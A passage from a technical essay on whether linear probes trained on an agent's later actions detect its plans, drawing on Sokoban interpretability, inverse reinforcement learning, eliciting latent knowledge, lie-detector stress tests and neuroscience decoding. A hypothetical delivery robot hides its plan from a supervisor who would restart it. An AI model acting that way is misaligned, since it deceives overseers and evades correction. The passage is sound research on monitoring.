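The connections between channels account for the growing and vanishing routes that Bush and colleagues saw. Some connections extend a route by one square in its own direction, forward from a box or backward from a target. Others continue it round a corner. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same connections carry back along the route until it disappears. Where two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other, and the one that is slightly stronger soon wins. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes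 stayed active. This evidence comes from the network's weights, so it does not depend on how well anyone's labels capture what the agent later did. (They did use later moves to check what individual channels predict.)

Taufeeque and colleagues also report that the earlier probes gave weight both to the path channels and to channels that merely varied along with them. Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe. The probes, trained on the agent's later actions, had detected a real plan mixed with other signals that help predict the same moves.

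Interventions had the highest success rates, 98.9% and 99.7%, on channels that hold only the agent's next action. These channels are the Sokoban equivalent of a steering command and predict almost nothing beyond the next move. A high success rate is therefore not enough to identify an intention, which depends on which behaviour the intervention changes and over how many steps.

The path channels can also hold a move that has to wait. Sometimes two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. The network keeps the second direction in a separate set of long-term channels and moves it into the short-term channels once the first box has passed. A probe trained only on the next push from that square learns to predict the first direction, although the network is storing both.

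The channels contain much less about why the agent prefers one route to another. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent a route's length. The agent tends to take short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Nothing in these channels corresponds to the small penalty for every step in its training reward, although somebody who watched the agent play would reasonably infer that it takes that penalty into account.

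### A language model in a maze

The evidence is thinner for language-model agents. In 2026, researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model, navigate grid mazes ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It could see the whole maze and chose one move at a time. A second network predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the predictions were right about the next move 40% of the time and about all of the next four moves 13% of the time. After the reasoning, the figures were 54% and 9%. The researchers take this to mean that reasoning shifts the activations from a longer plan towards the immediate choice.

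All these figures are above chance, but the second network was a transformer, which can compute far more than a linear probe. The model's activations also contained the rough positions of the agent and the goal, so the transformer may itself have computed a likely route from those positions.

The researchers also trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the activations, using the real maze as the label instead of the agent's behavior. They then calculated the best moves through the reconstructed maze. The agent's moves matched these 83% of the time, and 58% of its mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. However, the reconstructions rarely contained walls, and in a maze without walls, heading straight for the goal is always a good move. The agent could have been planning sensibly with a false picture of the maze, or heading for the goal without planning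 anything beyond the next move. The researchers did not test whether changing the activations would change the agent's route, which they list as future work.

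## Inferred rewards as labels

The probes on the Sokoban network could predict where a box would go, but not why the agent preferred that route. A reward function inferred from the agent's behavior would give a reason, and a probe could be trained on that estimate instead of the agent's next move. Whether this probe detects what the agent wants depends on how precisely the agent's behavior determines the reward, and on what else in the network correlates with the estimate.

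### From conduct to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function and train an agent to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers instead observe an agent's policy and look for a reward function that would explain it. They usually assume they know the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it and how likely each action is to lead to each next state. They also need a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

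Finally, they need a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common ones. The simplest is that the agent always makes the best choice. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, is that it makes better choices more often:

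P(*a* in state *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′))

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's expected discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The sum runs over all available actions, and β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. The remaining model, maximal causal entropy, gives the agent a bonus for being unpredictable.

Suppose the delivery robot turns left to the dock on 88% of the trips when it is carrying a parcel and its battery is at 30%. Under the Boltzmann model, β times the difference in value between the two turns equals ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The same trips therefore imply that turning left is worth about 2 more than turning right if β is 1, but only about 0.5 more if β is 4. If researchers assume instead that the robot always makes the best choice, they must conclude that the two turns are worth the same, since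 otherwise it would never turn right.

### Turning the estimate into labels

Suppose the researchers estimate that the robot's reward is 10 for a full battery and 4 for a prompt delivery. They can't train a probe on this estimate alone, because every set of activations from the robot would have the same label and a probe that ignored the activations would score perfectly. They need estimates that vary between states, episodes or agents.

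Researchers could label each state with its estimated value, which will be higher near the dock when the battery is low. But if the estimate depends only on the robot's position, battery level and parcel, a probe can reproduce it by reading those three things, even if nothing in the network works as a reward.

The researchers could instead estimate a separate reward function for each episode. If an episode is a single trip with one fork, this adds very little. A left turn suggests only that charging was worth at least as much as delivering on that trip, so the label "prefers charging" would go to exactly the trips already labelled "left". Using a whole day with forty forks as the episode is more useful, because the researchers could then distinguish days when the robot put charging first from days when it put deliveries first.

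Comparing agents would require training many robots and labelling each with the reward function inferred from its behaviour. The probe would then have to work across networks that may store the same thing in different places. It could also predict the labels by detecting some other difference between the robots, such as a habit of keeping to the left.

Inferred rewards have an advantage over future-action labels because they pool many choices. If the robot's wheels slip and it ends up in the wrong corridor, the future-action label for that trip is wrong, but a reward estimated from a thousand trips hardly changes. But researchers rely on the behavioural model to treat the odd turn as a mistake. If the robot went right because it had an urgent parcel, and nobody recorded the urgency, the same model would treat that turn as noise even though the robot had a good reason for it.

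Inferring rewards adds no observations of the agent and uses no information from inside the network. Two robots with identical records get identical labels, even if one plans to go on to the store room after charging and the other has no further plan. The circularity argument therefore applies as much to a probe's accuracy on these labels as to its accuracy on "left" and "right".

### Different rewards, the same turns

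A longer record would not remove the ambiguity. Even if the researchers knew what the robot does in every possible state, and that it always turns left at this fork, they could still explain its behavior in very different ways.

The robot might have a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including this one.

Or its reward might be shaped differently. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the optimal policies stay the same when γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) is added to the reward for every move from state *s* to state *s*′. In the example below, γ is 0.9, the trip ends at the dock or the store room, and Φ is 20 in the right-hand corridor and 0 everywhere else.

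| Move | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork to left-hand corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-hand corridor to dock | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fork to right-hand corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 18 |
| Right-hand corridor to store room | 4 | −20 | −16 |

Under the original reward, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Under the new reward, the robot gets 18 for entering the right-hand corridor but loses 16 on the next move. Going right is therefore worth 18 − 0.9 × 16, which is again 3.6. The additions always cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the robot starts.

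A third possibility is that the robot always picks the option it values least. Minimising −*R* leads to the same turn as maximising *R*, so the robot may value a full battery at 10 and always choose the best option, or value it at −10 and always choose the worst.

Researchers cannot use a probe's accuracy to choose between these explanations. If they replace every label with its negative, the fitting procedure reverses the signs of the probe's weights and constant, and the probe fits exactly as well as before. The change in shape also makes little difference to accuracy. It lowers the value of standing in the right-hand corridor from 4 to −16, but a linear probe can learn either number if the network represents which corridor the robot is in. With zero reward everywhere, the label is constant again, so the probe has nothing to learn.

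### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves a general result of this kind. It describes an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π completely wants to infer both *R* and *p*. But for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

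The proof uses a planner that outputs the agent's policy π for every reward function. With this planner, any reward function fits the agent's behavior.

Nobody would take such a planner seriously, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the conduct can be used to compute the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy:

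- a planner that always outputs this policy, with zero reward
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function reversed

Under the second pair, the robot wants to do exactly what it does. Labelling activations with that reward would again mean using the robot's actions as labels.

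A realistic account of a person probably needs a longer program, because a realistic planner has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture, and their other results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. But reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so program length cannot be used to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

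People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Researchers may have good reasons to make such assumptions about the robot. For example, they may know that its training favoured policies that kept the battery charged. But this is knowledge of how the robot was trained, which they could not have got from its turns.

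### What the right behavioural model would settle

If researchers know the agent's planner, they can infer much more from its behavior. A Boltzmann-rational robot with zero reward would turn left half the time, so the 88% figure would rule out zero reward. It would also rule out the reversed reward function, under which the robot would usually turn right.

Skalse and Abate show that, under both the Boltzmann and the maximal causal entropy models, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by the kind of reshaping in the table, by a redistribution of reward among the possible results of an action, or by both. A redistribution keeps the action's average reward the same. For example, if a door on the way to the store room is open half the time, the robot might get 4 either way, or 24 when the door is open and −16 when it is shut.

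These ambiguities are harmless as long as nothing else changes, because every reward function that fits the robot's policy ranks all possible policies in the same order. An agent that always makes the best choice reveals less about its reward function, because its actions identify the best choices but usually not the order of the others. For example, if a robot always turns left, we cannot tell how much less reward it would get from turning right.

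The guarantee fails when researchers apply the inferred reward to a new environment. If somebody props the door open permanently, the second version of the delivery reward predicts that the robot will go right for 24, while the first still predicts that it will go left for 10. A change in the discount factor has similar effects. At γ = 0.5, going left is worth 5 under both reward functions in the table, but going right is worth 2 under the original and 10 under the reshaped one. If Φ were 600 instead of 20, a change from 0.9 to 0.89 would be enough to reverse the prediction. Skalse and Abate prove that after any such change, however small, two reward functions that fitted the old conduct equally well can be about as far apart as their measure of distance allows. (For the discount factor, this requires an environment in which the agent's actions make some difference.)

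So a label that predicts the robot's turns well enough in its usual corridors may be badly wrong in unfamiliar ones, where an overseer would most want to know the robot's goals.

Errors in the behavioural model matter too. With the Boltzmann model, a wrong value of β still gives the right ranking of policies. In the example, changing β from 1 to 4 altered the size of the difference between the turns but not its direction. If the model instead assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, any error in that assumption can make the ranking wrong. Even a small mistake about the discount factor or how the environment works can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

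### An experimenter who chooses the environments

The best reply to these results is that researchers can choose the situations in which they observe an agent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward on another square, *y*, and pass through *y* whenever that doesn't lengthen its path. Moving the walls can distinguish between the two explanations. If the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11, it must get some reward at *y*, and the distances constrain the size of that reward.

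An experimenter with complete control over the environment can learn much more about an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states, staying in one or moving to the other, until its choices reveal the best and worst states. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and accepting a lottery that sends it permanently to the best state or the worst.

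Suppose that charging, the best state, is worth 10 to the robot, delivering is worth 4 and the worst state is worth 0. From the delivery state, the robot should accept a 50% chance of charging, refuse 25%, refuse 37.5% and accept 43.75%. After these four choices, the researchers know that delivering is worth between 3.75 and 4.375. They can run the search for all the states at once, so the number of environments they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the acceptable error.

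Few people have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried had an average error of more than 5 on the square it misjudged most. They found that a series of mazes worked well when they chose each one to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

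The method assumes that the agent chooses perfectly in every environment, including ones it has never encountered, and that the experimenter knows exactly how each environment works. It also assumes that the reward depends on the state and stays the same throughout, which fails for agents that behave differently when tested. Even when these assumptions hold, the method cannot rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which is compatible with anything the agent does.

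Testing the agent in more mazes also does not resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a perfect minimiser of −*R* acts like a perfect maximiser of *R* in every maze. But if researchers have good reason to consider an agent competent, a few well-chosen environments can rule out many rewards by providing new observations, which the inference alone cannot supply.

### Value neurons that encoded no values

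Neuroscientists have had a similar problem with brain recordings. Many believe that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values, meaning the reward an animal expects from each action. To estimate these values, researchers have an animal repeatedly choose between two actions, each rewarded with some probability, and fit a learning model to its choices and rewards. This method is related to inverse reinforcement learning, but the researchers know what reward the animal received and infer what it expected.

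In the usual model, the value of the chosen action *i* changes after each trial according to

*Q*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *Q*ᵢ(*t*) + α(*R*(*t*) − *Q*ᵢ(*t*))

where *R*(*t*) is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 otherwise, and α is a learning rate. With α at 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. The value of the other action stays the same, and the model chooses the action with the higher value more often. Researchers then test whether each neuron's activity correlates with the estimated values. If it correlates significantly with exactly one of them, they count it as an action-value neuron.

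Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this test to simulated neurons, whose function they knew, and to recordings unrelated to the task. Slightly under 10% of unrelated neurons should pass by chance.

| Neurons tested | Share that passed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that did encode an action value | 42% |
| Simulated neurons with randomly drifting activity | 42% |
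| Simulated neurons that encoded the policy of an agent without action values | 38% |
| Neurons from a monkey's motor cortex | 36% |
| Neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |

The action values used for the drifting neurons and both sets of recordings came from simulated sessions that had no connection with the neurons. The drifting neurons passed because the test treats every trial as independent evidence. An action value changes slowly as the animal learns, and a drifting neuron's activity also changes slowly, but independently of learning. Two slow trends often rise or fall together by chance, and a session of about 174 trials provides far fewer than 174 independent pieces of evidence. Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the false positives. In theory, longer sessions should produce more of them, because the threshold for significance falls as the number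 of trials grows.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore proposed a stricter test. If a neuron encodes an animal's action values, its activity should correlate better with the values from its own session than with those from other sessions. In simulations, 29% of the value neurons passed this test, while the drifting ones passed only about as often as expected by chance. They then applied the test to 214 neurons that other researchers had recorded from the striatum and a neighbouring region in rats. The standard method had classed 32% of these as action-value neurons, compared with 3.6% under the stricter test.

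The policy neurons passed for a different reason. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an agent that learned to prefer the better action without estimating what either action was worth. It adjusted a single number that set its probability of choosing action 1. They could still fit the usual model to its choices and obtain two "action values". The probability of choosing action 1 rises with the first value and falls with the second, so a neuron that encodes this probability should correlate with both. Because neurons are noisy, often only one of the correlations reaches significance. The researcher then concludes that the neuron encodes only that value, although the other correlation may exist without being significant. Adding the agent's choices to the analysis hardly helped, as 36% of the policy neurons still passed.

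Given this result, researchers can fit rewards and values to the robot's behavior and decode them from its activations even if its network has learned only how often to turn left in each situation. Comparing the probe with a baseline does not rule this out, because the activations may contain a policy that no outside observer could easily compute, and the inferred values may vary with that policy.

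### The reply from rats and monkeys

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) defended the original claim by reanalysing their own earlier recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. They used the session-swapping test and three alternatives. One replaced the rat's behaviour with simulated behaviour from a model fitted to the same animal. The other two scrambled the timing of a neuron's activity while preserving how strongly it fluctuated at each frequency. All four tests gave false positives at about the rate expected by chance on simulated neurons that drifted about as much as the real ones but encoded no values.

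In the real recordings from rats, the three alternative tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every brain area except the dorsolateral striatum. The session-swapping test found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this test may be too strict for their experiments. The better side always switched at the start of a block, and blocks were of similar length, so the action values in one session often resembled those in another. The activity of a genuine value neuron would then also correlate with action values from other sessions, and the neuron would fail the test.

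This strongly answers the objection about drift, at least for these recordings. Shin and colleagues did not reanalyse the neurons in the earlier study, so the result does not show that those neurons encode value. Drift may explain most of the apparent value signals in that study and only some of them elsewhere.

Shin and colleagues' answer to the objection about policy is less decisive. They used the difference between the two action values as a stand-in for policy and their sum as a stand-in for how good the situation was overall. A neuron that encodes only policy should follow the difference and not the sum. In most of the rat areas, the sum was the stronger signal, so these neurons probably don't all encode policy alone. But a neuron that follows the sum may encode how good the situation is instead of the value of a particular action. Depending on the area, between 0% and 22.7% of the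 neurons that responded to an action value responded to that alone. They conclude that individual neurons carry mixtures of these signals.

The monkeys' task avoided slow drift in the values by varying the rewards from trial to trial. However, coloured targets and yellow dots showed the monkeys how much juice they would get and how long they would have to wait. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had already objected to earlier experiments of this kind because neurons may encode the value of a cue rather than an action. The recordings therefore support the view that many brain areas contain information related to value. They don't establish whether the brain computes a separate value for each action and uses it to choose, and neither analysis tested this by changing the neurons' activity.

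### What decoding a reward would establish

Suppose a probe distinguishes the robot's charging-first days from its delivery-first days better than a strong baseline does, before the robot reaches the first fork. The activations then contain information that predicts a pattern in many later choices. That would be more useful to an overseer than a prediction of one turn, but the network might still contain only a policy that differs between the two kinds of day.

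An experiment that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommend for neurons could be adapted to check this. They would mix trials with different reward probabilities at random, and accept a neuron only if it followed both the sum and the difference of those probabilities. In their simulations, 32% of value neurons passed, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting ones. For the robot, researchers could install a faster charger and load a more urgent parcel at the same time, making both turns more valuable while keeping the choice between them as close as before. The probe's reading should rise if it tracks the value of charging, but stay the same if it tracks only the robot's tendency to turn left.

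An intervention could then test whether the robot uses the value. If it does, lowering the reading for charging should make the robot deliver first wherever charging and delivery compete, including at forks where the dock is on the right, without changing its other turns. If the intervention had an effect only at the usual fork, that would suggest a habit or a steering command.

Even a reward that passed both tests would be closer to a desire, in Bratman's terms, than to an intention. The robot can value charging at 10 and delivering at 4 all day, whichever it is about to do. When it stops at the dock with a parcel on board, we could know both values correctly and still not know whether it has already settled on going to the store room next.

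## Why agreement in training leaves divergence undecided

On most trips, the delivery robot goes where it planned to go. A probe trained on these trips would give the same outputs on them whether it detected the plan or predicted where the robot would go. The training labels therefore cannot guarantee that the probe will detect the plan when the robot goes somewhere else.

### Four kinds of divergence

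The robot may revise its plan before it acts. Suppose it plans to go right to the store room when it is ten metres from the fork, but then its battery level drops and it goes left. A probe reading of "right" at ten metres was correct at the time, but it counts as an error because the label is "left". The routes that the Sokoban agent dropped before moving may be examples of this.

Something may also block the robot's plan. Suppose it is heading for the dock, finds a closed door in the left-hand corridor and ends up in the other corridor, although it would still go to the dock if somebody opened the door.

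An agent can plan to do something only once a condition is met. The robot will deliver its parcel once its battery is full, so it goes left now as part of a plan that ends on the right.

Finally, the robot may hide its plan by acting as if it had another aim. Suppose it plans to spend the afternoon at the dock, but a supervisor is standing at the fork and restarts any robot that skips a delivery. The robot goes right with its parcel, just as an honest delivery robot would. This plan also depends on a condition, the supervisor's departure, but here the robot chooses its present behavior because of what an observer will conclude from it.

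In another case, a probe has no plan to detect. A robot may have no plan to skip deliveries, but its policy may still make it turn left if it ever passes a free charger with nobody around. The network would compute that turn only when the situation arose. A probe that finds no such plan today is correct, and an overseer who wants to know about the turn has to create the situation and watch.

### Two signals that always agree

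A small made-up example shows what the labels leave open. Let *p* be the robot's plan and *m* its visible course of action, each +1 for left and −1 for right. The network has only two activations, (*a*·*p*, *b*·*m*), where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two signals. Left and right are equally common, so the probe needs no added constant, and its score is

*s* = *w*₁*ap* + *w*₂*bm*

If the plan and the conduct agree on every training trip, then *m* = *p* and the score is (*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*)*p*. Every pair of weights with the same value of *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* therefore gives identical scores on all the training trips. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, these three probes are equally accurate:

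| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Score on an ordinary left-going trip | Sum of squared weights | Score when the plan is left but the robot is going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Researchers usually regularise a probe by penalising large weights during fitting. Among probes that give the same training scores, this selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and its weights are proportional to (*a*, *b*). When *p* = +1 and *m* = −1, its score is proportional to *a*² − *b*². With the same training labels, the probe therefore follows the conduct if *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, where *a*² − *b*² is −3, but follows the plan if *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, where it is +3.

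The probe favours the stronger signal because that signal needs a smaller weight to produce the same score. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that regularised linear probes in general favour directions in which activations vary a lot. The paper's remedy, whitening, rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It worked well in simulations where the misleading signal disagreed with the label on about 10% of training examples. If the two signals never disagree, the activations in our example vary along only one line, and whitening does not change the probe. If the signals sometimes disagree and the labels record conduct, whitening would help the probe learn conduct.

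In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this ambiguity in real language models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In one task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, and tested them on Bob's. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the output. One explanation is that the balance between *a* and *b* changes as the network gets closer to producing its answer. If so, researchers who choose a layer are also unknowingly choosing what the probe will track.

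Probes meant to detect lies have often learned a correlated signal instead. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave a model simple sums and told it to put its answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)" for 7 + 6, with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all the earlier probes they tested except one, which they describe as inverted, had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39 for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Guessing would give 0.5, so scores near zero mean that the probes were responding to something quite reliably, probably whether the answer followed the bracket instruction, which only the wrong answers did in this test.

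### Adding trips on which they differ

Suppose that the training set does contain some divergent trips, and that researchers label them as usual, by the corridor the robot entered. The label is now *m*, and on the divergent trips *p* = −*m*. A maximum-margin probe has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. It has to satisfy two conditions:

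*w*₂*b* + *w*₁*a* ≥ 1 on the ordinary trips

*w*₂*b* − *w*₁*a* ≥ 1 on the divergent trips

Together they require *w*₂*b* to be at least 1 + |*w*₁*a*|, so any weight on the plan, positive or negative, increases the weight needed on the conduct. The smallest solution is *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1/*b*, which gives the plan no weight even if *a* is a hundred times as large as *b*. Without noise, a single divergent trip is enough to produce this result.

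Divergent trips change the probe less under other fitting methods. A difference-in-means probe subtracts the average activations for one label from the average for the other. If 5% of trips diverge, its weights are proportional to (0.9*a*, *b*), so with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 its output still matches the plan on every divergent trip.

Where researchers know the plan, they can label the divergent trips by it. Training then favours reading the plan over the conduct, but the probe may still use the conduct signal. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a maximum-margin probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the feature it is meant to read would give 100% accuracy alone. This happens if the correlated feature also separates the examples closest to the decision boundary.

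Let *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 again for the robot, and suppose the plan signal is four times as strong as usual on the divergent trips in the training set. The maximum-margin weights are then (0.4, 0.3), and the probe classifies every training trip correctly, including the divergent ones. But on a divergent trip with a plan signal of ordinary strength, where the robot plans to go left and is going right, the score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the probe's output matches the conduct, not the plan. Including a few obvious cases of divergence in the training set may therefore do little to help the probe classify subtle ones.

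The same weakness is another reason to be cautious about experiments that erase information, such as the one adapted from Harding's criteria. Kumar and colleagues show that removing a concept along the direction a probe learned also damages the correlated feature, so a network that never used the concept can perform worse afterwards.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose the robot fails to carry out 5% of its plans, and its activations before the fork already encode both the plan and the turn it will actually take. On 1,000 test trips labelled by the turn the robot took, a probe that reads the plan perfectly scores 95%, because the label differs from the plan on 50 trips. A probe that predicts the turn but is wrong on 4% of trips would still score higher, at 96%.

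Researchers compare scores of this kind to make many choices, such as which layer to read and how heavily to penalise large weights. Each time, they would favour the probe that is worse at detecting divergence. In the last example, they would choose the maximum-margin probe, which scores 100%, over the difference-in-means probe, which scores 95% because it still used the plan.

The ceiling affects some divergences more than others. No probe can predict a wheel slipping, or a change of corridor caused by a door that closes after researchers have saved the activations. In those cases, a probe that reads the plan may be the best available. When the agent conceals its plan, however, the network produces the misleading turn and may well represent it in advance, so a probe trained on later actions could learn to predict that turn instead of the plan. The labels therefore do the most harm in the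 case that would worry an overseer most.

Mallen and colleagues avoided the ceiling in two ways. In their main comparison, they scored the probes only on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, so 1 meant following the correct answer and 0 meant following Bob's. They also used the earliest layer whose AUROC, on the kind of prompt used in training, exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did. If the best layer scores 0.99, any layer above about 0.966 qualifies. They chose this rule because middle layers had transferred better than late ones, which they could check only because they knew the correct answers. Someone who has only the robot's turns cannot identify the 50 divergent trips or tell whether a probe on an earlier layer would classify them better.

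### A reader that learns to imitate its judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem. In its thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond, and a model predicts what the security camera will show. The model's internal state may contain information that a thief has tampered with the camera, so the paper considers training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from that state. People supply the training answers, in situations simple enough for them to be confident. The reporter could learn to translate the information in the model's internal state, or it could learn to work out what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods give the same answers as long as the person would be right, but they give different answers when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice.

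If people make systematic mistakes in the training answers, the reporter that imitates people fits those answers better than the one that translates the model's knowledge. The robot's conduct labels have the same effect. If we treat a label as a record of the robot's plan, the label is wrong whenever the robot does not carry out that plan, and a conduct predictor reproduces the mistake.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves formal versions of both points for agents that answer questions. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all circumstances will imitate the evaluator. The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It shows only that training can still produce an imitator, provided the method doesn't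 favour some agents over others that do equally well. Regularising a probe does favour the stronger signal, but that signal may not be the plan.

The comparison is limited because, in one respect, the robot's probe can learn the wrong answer more easily than the reporter can. A linear probe is too simple to work out what a human judge would believe about a video. But it doesn't have to work out what the robot will do, because the network must compute the robot's next movement anyway and the probe can read the result.

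As a practical measure, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any one of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails in a new situation will probably give the answer a person would have given, so an alarming answer deserves attention even if only a few reporters give it. Researchers could similarly train probes on several layers, with different penalties, and stop the robot if any probe reads "dock" while the robot is heading for the store room. This would work only if at least one probe tracked the robot's plan, and the researchers could not choose probes by how accurately they predict the robot's conduct, because that might eliminate the one they need.

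Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels from untrustworthy cases. They recorded how their probes in all layers responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the responses were on harder ones. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector was near-perfect on almost all the tasks where the model had properly learned Bob's mistakes and weaker on the others, so it was probably not just picking up Bob's name. A similar detector could flag an unusual trip by the robot, but it would not distinguish a concealed plan from an unfamiliar obstacle. If the robot had also been concealing its plan on the reference trips, the concealment would look normal.

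## Training a probe where the plan is known

The delivery robot may revise its plan, find it blocked, postpone it or hide it, and on those trips its turns are poor labels for the plan. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the probe on trips where something other than the robot's own choice determines its plan. For example, they could close the right-hand corridor before the robot sets out, so that the dock is the only place it can sensibly plan to go. They would then use the probe on trips where both corridors are open. Neuroscientists have tried this approach on monkeys.

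### Monkeys with one reachable target

In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) gave two monkeys, J and N, a maze to solve by reaching. A monkey touched a spot at the centre of a screen and saw two targets and four barriers. It had to keep still until a go signal, which came after an unpredictable delay of up to a second. It then moved a cursor round the barriers to a target. Both targets earned the same reward. The monkey could reach either target on free-choice trials, but a barrier made one unreachable on forced-choice trials.

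During the wait, electrodes recorded about 100 to 200 neurons or small groups of neurons in two brain areas that prepare and produce arm movements. Kaufman and colleagues trained a linear decoder (neuroscientists' term for a probe on brain activity) only on forced-choice trials, where the monkeys had little reason to plan a reach they could not make and almost never attempted one. On a free trial, a monkey might plan to reach left and then reach right, and a future-action label would mark the whole wait as "right". The decoder used the same weights throughout the wait, so its reading could change only if the neurons' activity changed.

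The reading 200 milliseconds before the hand moved matched the reach on 99% of held-out forced trials for J and 94% for N. On free trials, it matched on 96% and 88% in the datasets with at least 1,000 trials, and 80% in N's two smaller datasets.

The free-trial scores need a baseline, because both monkeys had strong habits. In N's largest dataset, N went left on at least 98% of trials for three of the four free barrier arrangements, and on 20% for the fourth. If the four were equally common, an observer who knew these habits could have guessed about 94% of N's choices correctly, more than the decoder did. The same calculation for J gives about 88%, less than J's decoder got right.

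Habits cannot explain why the reading sometimes changed sides during a single wait when the barriers had not moved. Kaufman and colleagues counted a change of mind only if the reading was at least ten times as likely to come from a forced left trial as from a forced right one at one moment, and the reverse at another. They also counted these changes on trials where they had moved a barrier during the wait.

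| Trials | Share with a large swing |
|---|---|
| One target blocked throughout | 2% |
| Both targets open throughout | 13% |
| One target blocked, then opened; monkey kept to the other target | 5% |
| One target blocked, then opened; monkey went to it | 40% |
| One target hard to reach, then made easy; monkey kept to the other target | 12% |
| One target hard to reach, then made easy; monkey went to it | 41% |

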